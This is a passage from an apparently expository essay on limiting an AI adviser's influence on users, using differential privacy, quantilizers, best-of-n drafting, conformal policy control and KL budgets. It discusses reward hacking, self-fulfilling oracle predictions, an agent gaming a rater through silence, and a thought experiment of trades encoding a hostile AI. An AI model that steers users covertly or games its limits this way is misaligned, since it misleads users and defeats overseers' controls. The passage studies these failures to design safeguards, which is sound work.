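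The copyright limit also covers only increases in probability. An influence budget needs a limit in both directions, because an adviser can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose the reference adviser mentions a safety risk in 30% of its answers. If the AI never mentions it, answers that omit the risk rise from 70% to 100% of the total, a factor of about 1.43, which a one-sided epsilon of 0.36 permits. A two-sided limit of the same size would require the AI to mention the risk in at least 21% of its answers.

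*Anchored Decoding* provides good evidence that a modest reference model can restrain a much more capable one without spoiling its output. In one pair, the safe model has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on openly licensed text, while the model it restrains has 70 billion. Running both took about 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the measurable gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, and kept nearly all of the risky model's fluency and factual accuracy. The paper proposes the framework for any setting where a capable model must stay close to a trusted one.

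Advice is probably a harder setting than copyright. A model can avoid copying a novel and still write well, but much of the value of a strong adviser lies in disagreeing with a weaker one. If the reference adviser leads users to the right choice 60% of the time and the AI does so 99% of the time, mistakes fall from 0.4 to 0.01 and the epsilon is at least ln 40, about 3.7. The AI pays most on the questions where it helps most. (Quantilizers, which sample from the better-rated part of a reference adviser's answers, limit this departure by design.)

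Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, raises a different objection, that closeness to a safe model on each prompt gives no guarantee over many prompts. He constructs a case in which a user sends a fixed series of prompts and recovers k bits of the training data with each one. At 10 bits per prompt, the user would recover a 10,000-bit text after 1,000 prompts. This is consistent with the composition theorems, under which the per-prompt limits would add up to 10,000 bits. Because the copyright definition never caps that total, Cohen's result is a good argument for keeping a ledger.

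The comparison also depends on having a trustworthy reference adviser. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm for cases where we know that s of k models are safe, but not which ones. The algorithm draws an answer from one of the k models at random. It then averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divides by the average over all k, and keeps the answer with the resulting probability. Suppose three models give an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and s is 2. The two lowest average 0.1 and all three average 0.267, so the algorithm keeps the answer 37.5% of the time. After a set number of rejections, it declines to answer. An answer that only one model favours therefore rarely gets through, but a bias that all the models picked up from similar training would not be filtered out.

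### One agenda against another

The comparison closest to the original definition changes only the AI's agenda and keeps the question and the conversation the same. The agenda plays the part of Ada's entry. Epsilon limits the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the AI gives an answer when it has agenda A and the probability that it gives the same answer when it has agenda B. Again, the limit applies to the answer and carries over to the decision.

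If the AI leads Maya to the right choice 90% of the time whichever boiler maker sponsors it, and its answers have the same probabilities under both sponsors, its epsilon is zero. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know that repair was right or to find a trusted adviser. Tschantz and colleagues note that an epsilon of zero is the same as noninterference, a computer security property under which no information flows from an input to an output.

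The tilted adviser names its sponsor's product with probability 0.525. If the rival were the sponsor, the adviser would presumably name that same product with probability 0.475. The epsilon between these two agendas is ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.100, roughly twice the 0.0513 in the running example, which compares the tilted adviser with an even-handed one.

This comparison misses any influence the agendas share. Two boiler makers both want Maya to replace her boiler. If the AI pushes her toward replacement equally hard under either sponsor, swapping one for the other does not reveal the push. Including an empty agenda, with no sponsor, in the comparison solves this. If each sponsored version stays within ε of the unsponsored one, any two sponsored versions stay within 2ε of each other.

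Comparing the AI's advice with what it would say without a sponsor misses influences that are the same under every agenda, including the empty one. The AI may flatter Maya, encourage her to ask it about everything, or be wrong about boilers. An honest error that raises her chance of the wrong choice to 90% under every agenda uses none of the budget, so a budget built on this comparison can't replace ordinary checks on accuracy.

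Changing the agenda can also be difficult. An auditor with access can delete an operator's instruction to favour a sponsor, because it is a line of text, but can't delete a preference acquired in training the same way. For copyright, Vyas and colleagues describe the direct approach of retraining the model without the work in question, but retraining a large model for every suspected preference would be very expensive.

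A sponsor's interest can also reach the answers through both the operator's instruction and thousands of promotional pages in the training data, just as Ada's genes reached the survey through Byron's entry as well as her own. Deleting the instruction tests only the first route. Anyone who makes a claim about epsilon should therefore state exactly which variable the auditor changed.

| Comparison | Epsilon is the logarithm of | Applies to | Maya's answer costs | Influence it does not count |
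|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against no advice | Her probability of a decision with the answer, over her probability without it | Her decision | 1.61 | None that changes the decision |
| AI against reference adviser | The AI's probability of an answer, over the reference adviser's | The answer, and so her decision | At least 0.69 | Anything the reference adviser would also have caused |
| One agenda against another | The probability of an answer under agenda A, over its probability under agenda B | The answer, and so her decision | 0 | Honest error, and any influence the agendas share |

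The agenda comparison is better suited to a budget meant to catch hidden steering, but the reference comparison is easier to compute answer by answer. The two coincide when the reference adviser is the same AI without its agenda, and the even-handed adviser in the running example can be read as that version. If no such version exists, the operator has to use a different reference adviser, and some of the AI's improvements will then use up budget.

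### Influence the user asked for

Someone trying to quit smoking may ask the AI to push her hard. She has requested this influence, so counting it against the budget would defeat her purpose.

Her request is already exempt in the agenda comparison, because both sides of the comparison include it in the conversation. If the comparison is with a reference adviser, the exemption depends on whether that adviser would push equally hard when asked. Vyas and colleagues discuss a similar copyright case, in which a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the limit still holds. They consider this reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for what a user pastes into it.

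*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, by Livni, Moran and colleagues, offers a more general tool. It relaxes differential privacy so that a program can depend without limit on a few designated inputs, while the usual limit holds for every other input. In the simplest version, someone chooses the designated inputs beforehand. For an AI adviser, the user's stated goals would be designated, and the sponsor's interest and the developer's preferences would stay under the limit.

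In another version, the program itself chooses which inputs to credit and lists them with its output. If it sometimes leaves an input uncredited, its outputs on those occasions must have nearly the same probabilities as if the input had never existed. Livni and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with a boundary. Only a few points, the support vectors, determine the boundary. Removing any other point doesn't move it, so a program that credits the support vectors meets the condition with epsilon and delta both at zero.

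For an adviser, crediting an input would amount to labelling an answer as sponsored, and unlabelled answers would have to look as though the sponsor didn't exist. This rule puts no limit on the sponsor's influence over labelled answers. An adviser could label 100 of its 1,000 answers, name the sponsor's product in all of them, and stay even-handed in the other 900. It would make 50 extra recommendations for the sponsor, twice as many as the tilted adviser, and still satisfy the rule with an epsilon of zero.

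Livni and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the choice of designated inputs must be differentially private. They prove that this limits how much the choice can favour one kind of input. If 10% of the candidates are of that kind, they make up, on average, at most 10% times e^ε of those chosen, plus a small term for delta. With ε at 1.10, that is about 30%. A similar rule could stop an adviser from proposing exemptions mainly on subjects that suit its sponsor.

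Cohen compares what a user does with what the same user would have done in a "clean room", a hypothetical world in which the training data contain nothing that stems from the protected work. His guarantee is that if a user's probability of copying is at most β in the clean room, it is at most κ in the real world. Someone who sets out to copy would have a probability above β even in the clean room, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. For advice, the clean room would contain an AI trained on nothing that stems from the sponsor. If Maya would rarely buy that sponsor's boiler there, she should rarely buy it after talking to the real AI. But if she already wanted one before the conversation, the purchase is her own doing. Cohen proves that differentially private training provides the guarantee when the data meet a strict condition on duplicates. Thousands of online reviews of a sponsor would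 violate that condition.

These exemptions assume that the request came from the user. But a year of slanted answers might lead her to ask for strong recommendations, and nothing would then limit those recommendations. Post-processing gives some protection, because the bound on the answers' influence also covers her decision to grant an exemption. If she would grant one 1% of the time with an even-handed adviser, and the answers so far have a total epsilon of 1, the adviser's agenda can raise that to at most 2.7%. At a total epsilon of 10, the bound gives practically no protection. It would be safer to collect exemptions before the advice starts, or through a channel the adviser doesn't control.

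### When the user changes, and when the baseline does

Maya's preferences may change after some months with an AI. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated such changes for recommenders, which choose what content people see. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the simulated users' preferences to a single point, and one trained only on immediate engagement did so less. To represent having no recommender, they used one that shows random items. Under it, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

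To score these changes, Carroll and colleagues value the items users choose under a given recommender twice, once by the preferences the users have acquired and once by the preferences they would have had under a trusted baseline. The difference measures the unwanted shift. By this score, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of trusted shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will also penalise harmless influence. A random adviser would also be a poor baseline for Maya, because its advice about boilers would be bad.

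Adaptive composition handles a changing user more neatly, provided we specify how the reference adviser would answer after every possible history, including those it would hardly ever have produced. Maya responds to a given history in the same way whichever adviser produced it. So when we divide the probability of a year's conversation with the AI by its probability with the reference adviser, the probabilities of her questions cancel and only the answer ratios remain. Maya is therefore at most e^ε times as likely to end the year with new tastes as she would have been with the reference adviser, where ε is the total from basic composition.

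A language model can serve as this kind of reference because an operator can give it the full transcript and compute the probability of any next answer. *Anchored Decoding* does this for each fragment of text, comparing the two models given the same preceding text. A file of an old adviser's past answers would not work. Asking what the reference adviser would have told Maya in January would not work either, because the limits would then refer to different conversations and the probabilities of Maya's questions wouldn't cancel.

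The ledger still doesn't count the reference adviser's own influence. Suppose the reference adviser and the AI both name the sponsor's product 60% of the time. The ledger stays at zero all year, while the user hears 100 more sponsored recommendations than an even-handed adviser would give. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports the same gap in work on robots. The baseline at each step is the robot doing nothing, so the method doesn't penalise damage that would have happened anyway. For a driver, the paper suggests following the road as a better baseline, but warns that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general.

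Updating the reference adviser makes this worse. Suppose a company checks each new version of its AI against the previous version, with a limit of 0.0513 per answer, and the first version is even-handed. Each update can cut the rival's share of recommendations by 5%, so after ten updates the rival's share could fall from 50% to 30% and the sponsor's could rise to 70%, even though every update passes its check. The limits add up across versions just as they do across answers, so a company that wants to rule out this drift has to compare each new version with the first.

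A frozen reference adviser goes out of date. If a manufacturer recalls a heater, a reference adviser without this information might still recommend it half the time. An AI that has the information and recommends the heater 1% of the time would use ln 50, or about 3.9, of its influence budget on one sensible answer. One way to avoid this is to show both advisers the recall notice before they answer. The notice is then part of their shared history, so its effect doesn't count against the budget, even if the notice is misleading.

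### Oracles that earn nothing for steering

The counterfactual oracle uses the no-advice comparison for a different purpose. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions would learn to make them come true. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy and so scares away the company's investors.

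Armstrong and O'Rourke's design hides the answer at random, with some small probability. When people can read the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero. When the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)², is one such rule. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. As Everitt and colleagues put it in causal terms, whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it has no means of doing so.

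Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If investors didn't see the prediction, the company earned a fixed base profit. If they did, it earned 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a base profit of 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 once investors read this. A network rewarded for accuracy on predictions that investors read could instead predict 10.5, which would be exactly right because the company would then earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

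The design removes the motive to steer, but people who read the answer still react to it. In the experiment, the honest prediction of 6 raised profits by 1.8. In differential privacy's terms, the design sets no epsilon, and one answer could still completely change a user's decision. The guarantee also covers only the reward for steering, so it doesn't protect against bias from other sources, such as skewed training data.

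The method also has conditions that advice often fails to meet. Someone must be able to score the answer without anyone having read it. To ask whether a treatment works, researchers would have to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Nobody could score an answer about whether Maya should change careers this way. The method can also fail when people repeat a question. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, and the self-fulfilling effect returns.

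Where the conditions hold, as with forecasts of prices or repair costs, a counterfactual oracle would make a good reference adviser. Its training never rewarded it for influencing anyone, which addresses part of the influence that a comparison with a reference adviser doesn't count. An epsilon limit could then keep the deployed AI's advice close to the oracle's.

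## Limiting how far each answer departs from a reference adviser

Once an operator has a reference adviser, it needs a rule that keeps the AI close to that adviser on every answer. The rule should still let the AI prefer good answers to bad ones and should produce a number the operator can record in the ledger.

### Sampling from the best part of the reference

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a rule called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with an AI that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Such an AI is a maximiser, meaning it picks the highest-scoring action, however strange. A quantilizer ranks actions by the same score but picks at random from the best fraction q of what the reference would do. It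 behaves exactly like the reference at q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q shrinks toward zero.

Suppose Maya asks about her boiler. The reference adviser tells her to claim on the warranty with probability 0.1, pay for a repair with probability 0.2, wait with probability 0.3 and replace the boiler with probability 0.4. The AI ranks the answers in that order, best first, and uses q = 0.25. The probability of the warranty answer rises to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The same division would give the repair answer 0.8, but it gets only the remaining 0.6. The AI never tells her to wait or replace the boiler.

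No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. An answer's share is p(a)/q, where p(a) is the reference's probability of giving answer a. Every answer ranked above the cut-off gets its full share, and every answer below it gets nothing. The answer at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* is never more than its full share. The answers at or above the cut-off have a combined reference probability of at least q, so their shares add up to at least 1, and what remains after the higher-ranked answers get their shares is at most the last answer's own share. In Maya's case the repair answer became three times as likely, within the limit of four.

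So ln(1/q) takes the place of epsilon, and at q = 0.25 it is about 1.39. The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the limit would hold even if the AI ranked its answers by a sponsor's profit.

But this bound holds in only one direction. The quantilizer never tells Maya to wait, while the reference adviser sometimes does, so the ratio of the reference's probability to the quantilizer's is infinite. Limiting decreases in probability as well requires a delta of 1 − q, because the quantilizer can drop answers that make up that much of the reference's total probability. These deltas add up quickly over many answers.

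Mixing in the reference's own answers avoids this problem, though Taylor's rule does not include that step. The AI answers exactly as the reference would with probability 0.95, and otherwise quantilizes with q = 0.5. Every answer's probability is then between 0.95 and 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 times its reference probability. The tilted adviser in the running example is this mixture with the sponsor's interest as the score, so it names the sponsor's product with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525.

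Taylor also proved that if the score leaves out some cost, a quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most 1/q times the reference adviser's. The bound requires that the score leave out no benefits. Suppose half of the reference adviser's answers do 10 points of hidden harm and the other half do 10 points of hidden good, for an average of zero. The bound would then be zero, but if the top-scoring answers all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does 10 points of hidden harm on average.

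Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the points leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including the only one covered by the theoretical guarantee. Carey trained networks to approximate the quantilizers, so the 1/q limit did not strictly apply.

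### From two games to a thousand answers

The factors multiply when a quantilizer makes several choices. In a published example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that many points. The reference player names numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. The reference player names two numbers in that range 1/64 of the time, so the quantilizer is 64 times as likely to name any such pair. If some hidden harm happens only when both numbers are that high, the quantilizer causes it 64 times as often as the reference player does.

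A quantilizer can instead treat the two games as a single decision. The best eighth of all pairs are those whose scores add up to at least 1.5, and sampling from them makes no pair more than 8 times as likely as it is for the reference player. The same harm then happens 8 times as often. This lowers the average total score from about 1.88 to 1.67, compared with 1 for the reference player. When the choices are made separately, each uses an epsilon of ln 8, about 2.08, and basic composition gives a total of ln 64, about 4.16.

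Holding 1,000 separate answers to a total factor of 8 is much harder. This requires (1/q)^1000 = 8, so q is about 0.998, and for each answer the AI can rule out only the worst 0.2% of what the reference adviser would say. Ruling out the worst 5% each time corresponds to the basic total of 51.3 in the running example.

Choosing a whole year's answers at once would allow far more selection, but an adviser has to answer each question before it sees the later ones. Suppose the value of each answer is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the games, so a year of reference advice is worth about 500 points. Dropping the worst 0.2% of possible answers to each question adds about one point. Sampling from the best eighth of complete years would add about 15 points under the same total factor of 8.

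We could loosen the limit if we assumed that harm is additive, meaning that the year's harm is the sum of the harms of single answers. If each answer's average harm were at most 8 times the reference's, the year's average harm would be too, however many answers the AI gave. The AI could then sample every answer from the best 12.5% instead of the best 99.8%. The count of extra recommendations in the running example relies on the same assumption.

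### Harmless choices that spell out a harmful one

A thought experiment about share trading shows what the assumption can miss. Every minute an AI buys or sells one share, where the reference trader would decide which to do by tossing a fair coin. Another computer writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI.

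Each trade looks harmless, since the reference trader would have made it half the time and the AI is therefore at most twice as likely to make it. The harm comes from the order of the trades, not from any single trade, so it isn't limited to twice the reference trader's harm, as it would be if harm were additive across trades. If the program fills the file, the reference trader would produce it with probability 2^−1,000,000, and the AI produces it with certainty. Basic composition allows for this difference. At ln 2 per trade, the total epsilon is about 693,000, so the AI can be up to e^ε = 2^1,000,000 times as likely as the reference trader to produce a given sequence of trades.

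If each trade is quantilized independently, the trades would not normally form a program, because that would require coordinating them. But an adviser that remembers its earlier answers can coordinate them, and coordinated advice can do harm without a hostile program. Suppose an investor asks for 20 recommendations over several years, each time choosing between two equally sound investments, one of which is in property. An even-handed adviser would recommend property all 20 times in about one in a million cases. An adviser that always picks property makes each recommendation only twice as likely, and each is defensible alone, but the investor ends up with all her money in one market. With a per-answer limit of 0.0513, the chance of that portfolio could rise to only about 2.7 in a million.

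### Choosing among drafts

An operator usually can't list and rank every possible answer, but it can ask the reference adviser for several drafts and return the one that scores highest. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing as the reference, with about 1/q drafts per answer. With n drafts, the AI can return an answer a only if at least one draft is a, which happens with probability at most n × p(a). The epsilon for increases is therefore at most ln n, however the drafts are scored.

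*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the exact distribution of the best of n drafts. If u is an answer's rank under the reference, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the density is n × u^(n−1), which peaks at n for the top-ranked answer. With eight drafts, the average rank is 0.89. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 also caps the increase in any answer's probability at a factor of 8, but its average rank is 0.94 because it applies the full increase to the top eighth of answers and never picks the rest.

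Selecting more strongly by generating more drafts takes a lot of computation. Going from 8 drafts to 16 doubles the computation but allows only one further doubling of any answer's probability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that the method improves little on the reference model for the computation it uses, and that it loses safety as it gains power.

A tight limit takes little compute to enforce, however. Suppose the AI returns a single draft on 499 answers out of 500, chosen at random, and the better of two drafts on the other. No answer's probability then changes by more than 0.2%. Over 1,000 answers, these changes compound to a factor of at most about 7.4 in either direction, and the operator generates only two extra drafts on average. But so little selection can hardly improve the advice.

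### Conformal policy control

Many operators will already have trained an AI to give better answers, and will want to know how much of the improvement they can safely use. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) answers this by capping the likelihood ratio, which is the AI's probability of an action divided by a safe policy's probability of the same action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use past data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

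The operator first states a tolerance, such as harmful answers at most 10% of the time, and supplies a safe policy that meets it. The operator then collects answers from the safe policy and records which are harmful. For a trial cap β, each answer's provisional probability is the smaller of the optimised AI's probability and β times the safe policy's. These provisional probabilities may not add up to 1, so the method divides them by their sum, ψ.

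The method next estimates how often the capped AI would do harm, using only the safe policy's record. Suppose the record has 100 answers, of which 5 were harmful, and the capped AI is 1.5 times as likely to give each of those 5. Counting each of them 1.5 times, and the others slightly less than once, gives a harm rate of 7.5%. The method then adds an imaginary harmful answer with the largest weight, here 1.5, to stand for the next, unseen answer. The rate becomes 9/101.5, or 8.9%, and this cap passes. If the capped AI were twice as likely to give the harmful answers, the rate would be 12/102, or 11.8%, and the cap would fail.

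The search starts with a very small β, at which the capped AI matches the safe policy, and raises it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. It then uses the last cap that passed. Choosing the loosest cap that looks safe tends to favour estimates that are too low by chance. Searching upward from a small β helps correct for this, as does the imaginary answer.

Rejection sampling then enforces the cap without changing the AI's training. The operator draws an answer from the safe policy and keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood ratio divided by β, or always keeps it if the ratio exceeds β. After a rejection, the operator draws again. When β is large, it is more efficient to draw from the optimised AI and reject answers whose likelihood ratio is too high.

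Dividing by ψ matters for a ledger because it can raise the final ratio as high as β/ψ. Suppose the safe adviser names the sponsor's product half the time, the optimised AI names it 90% of the time, and the cap β is 1.05, which looks like the limit in the running example. The provisional probabilities are 0.525 for the sponsor's product and 0.1 for the rival's, so ψ is 0.625. Dividing by ψ gives 0.84 and 0.16. The sponsor's product is now 1.68 times as likely as under the safe adviser, and the rival's probability has fallen by a factor of more than 3.

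To get the intended 52.5%, the operator has to set β to about 0.22. Rejection sampling from the safe adviser then keeps every draft that names the sponsor's product and about 90% of those that name the rival's. Since ψ depends on the question, the same β uses different amounts of budget on different questions, and the operator has to estimate ψ each time. Capping the ratio also sets no lower limit on the probability of answers that the AI dislikes.

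The method guarantees that the average rate of harm stays within the tolerance, plus a term that is small if replacing one record barely changes the chosen β. Prinster and colleagues prove this for exact weights, but their experiments use approximations because exact weights require too much computation. They also point out that the guarantee is an average over situations, which is less informative about one person's decision, and that it depends on the mix of questions staying stable. Advice could shift that mix, since it can change what a user asks next.

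A tolerance for harm could also lead to a cap that is far too loose for influence. If calibration allowed a final ratio of 3, each answer could use an epsilon of 1.10, and a year's basic total could reach about 1,100. To budget influence, the operator would have to work in the opposite order, deriving the cap from the per-answer limit and then using calibration to check that the capped adviser is safe enough.

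### What the experiments tested

The paper's medical question-answering experiment is the closest to advice, but it doesn't use the likelihood-ratio cap. Instead, it tests the calibration method as a way to decide which claims to delete from an answer. Prinster and colleagues used 4,851 medical questions from four sources. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered them, GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had judged each claim against a reference answer. The method deleted claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The aim was to keep the false share of the remaining claims under a target while retaining as many true claims as possible.

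This share can increase as the threshold rises, because a stricter filter can remove true claims faster than false ones. Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss, so Prinster and colleagues needed a generalised version. They tested 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, using 70% of the questions for calibration and 30% for testing. They averaged the results over repeated random splits (the paper gives the number as 25 in one place and 10 in another). In their graphs, the generalised method kept the false share at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

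The result is good evidence that the calibration works on medical text, but it provides no evidence about whether a ratio cap limits influence on patients, because the study didn't cap the model's probabilities or have patients read the answers.

Two other experiments did use the cap. In one, a learning program chose which records to study next from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The cap kept the rate of forbidden choices at its 20% target while prediction errors fell, and in some cases the capped program was more accurate than the uncapped one. In the other, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed artificial sequences in a task that resembles protein engineering. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose to nearly 80%. Moderate caps improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

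### Maximum ratio or average divergence

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning commonly keep it near a reference using a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average privacy loss over the answers that the AI actually gives, and for the tilted adviser it is 0.00125 per answer. A trainer can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the AI's reward.

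As Prinster and colleagues note, a cap on the maximum ratio implies a cap on KL divergence. But the ratio can be very large even when KL divergence is small. Suppose an adviser recommends a dangerous product once in 10,000 answers, and the reference adviser recommends it once in a billion. The ratio is 100,000, which is an epsilon of 11.5. The KL divergence is only about 0.00105, lower than the tilted adviser's, because KL divergence is an average over answers and such rare answers contribute little to it.

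| Rule | Most an answer's probability can rise | Most it can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with fraction q | By a factor of 1/q | To zero |
| Best of n drafts | By a factor of n | Almost to zero |
| Better of two drafts on a random share s of answers | By a factor of 1 + s | To 1 − s of its former value |
| Likelihood-ratio cap β, rescaled | By a factor of β/ψ | To zero |
| KL limit | No fixed factor | To zero, if the answer was uncommon enough |

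A penalty is also weaker than a limit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward swamped the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore redesigned the agent so that its total divergence could not exceed a set budget. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who proposed the clean-room test for copyright.)

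Even a strict KL budget allows sudden changes. Ten nats (units based on natural logarithms) would let an adviser always do something the reference would do once in 22,026 times. The adviser could stay even-handed all year and then use the whole budget in one conversation. A per-answer limit prevents this. If every log-ratio stays between −0.0513 and 0.0513, the average log-ratio is at most 0.00132 nats per answer, so using ten nats would take about 7,600 answers.

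### When the reference is an imitation

The main argument by Cohen and colleagues applies even when the AI stays within its budget. An operator rarely knows how likely the people it trusts are to give each answer. It has only a model trained to imitate them, and the AI can stay close to that model without staying close to the people.

Suppose a trusted human adviser would never recommend a particular investment scheme. The imitator was trained on only a finite number of the adviser's answers, which don't rule the scheme out, so it recommends the scheme with probability 0.001. The divergence that training minimises is only about 0.001, so by that measure the imitator is an excellent copy. An AI that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the trusted adviser, because it sometimes recommends a scheme the adviser never would.

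A maximum-ratio cap does not remove this error, but it limits how much the AI can amplify it. With a factor of 1.0526 per answer, the AI could recommend the scheme up to about 1.05 times in 1,000 answers, compared with once for the imitator and never for the trusted adviser.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that the gap can be serious in unfamiliar situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the trusted people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the people well, there is another that makes identical predictions until something happens that has never happened before, such as a user asking about a newly invented product, and then switches to maximising the AI's reward.

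Both programs fit the past data equally well, because the event has not yet occurred. The second program is longer only by the instructions that describe the event, the reward and the switch. If those instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the original. The AI can then make the switch certain by using about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, of its budget once, and it uses no more afterwards. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but it barely helps, because the safe budget grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

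No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model they described as nearly state of the art. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

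With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. Continuing it used almost none, because Mixtral assigns high probability to the continuation of a pattern. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than its budget suggests.

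In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the untrained model's transcript over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without changing the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the silence was at least as frequent. They advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

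The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern with only a small measured departure from the imitator's usual behavior. It doesn't test whether strategies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

The most worrying problem for an influence budget is that continuing a run of biased answers can use little of it. A reference adviser that is a language model reading the whole transcript also reads the AI's earlier answers. Suppose it names the sponsor's product half the time in a fresh conversation but 80% of the time after a run of such recommendations. An AI that uses some of its budget to start the run can then name the product 80% of the time without using any more. One possible defence is hiding the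 AI's earlier answers from the reference adviser. The per-answer limits would still add up, but the reference adviser couldn't follow up on anything the AI had said.

### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of models that all explain the trusted people's behaviour reasonably well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models put the chance of a repair recommendation at 0.6 and 0.5, and of a replacement at 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator uses 0.5 for repair and 0.4 for replacement. The missing 0.1 is the probability that it asks a human for help. (Consensus sampling, which declines to answer when trusted models disagree, works in a similar spirit.)

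If the set contains the true model of the trusted people, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an answer a higher probability than they would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator therefore also holds relative to the people. The same reasoning covers a cap on increases in the ratio. If the AI is at most 1.05 times as likely as the imitator to give an answer, it is at most 1.05 times as likely as the people to give it, so it can never recommend the scheme that they would never recommend.

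Earlier work showed that the imitator's need for help shrinks toward zero over time. But nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of separately trained models as a first step, though they hesitate to rely on it where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A later paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derives conditions under which generating more drafts first improves the true quality of the chosen answer, then reduces it as the AI starts to exploit errors in the score. The same rise and fall can appear as KL divergence from the reference grows, so a larger budget may lead to worse advice.

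*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the score instead of to the reference, subtracting a penalty when the score is uncertain. This tends to happen with answers that are unusual for the reference model. An adviser could combine the penalty with a draft limit, since choosing the best of n drafts makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, whatever the scoring rule. The penalty would make the AI less likely to choose an answer because of a scoring error, but it would not correct the reference model's errors about the people it imitates.

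## Limits based on short answers or on past accuracy

Every limit in the previous section compares the AI with a model of a trusted adviser, so an error in that model weakens the limit. An operator can limit the AI without such a model by making it choose from a short list of answers, which leaves it little room to steer, or by giving it more influence only as its past answers turn out to be right.

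### Counting the possible answers

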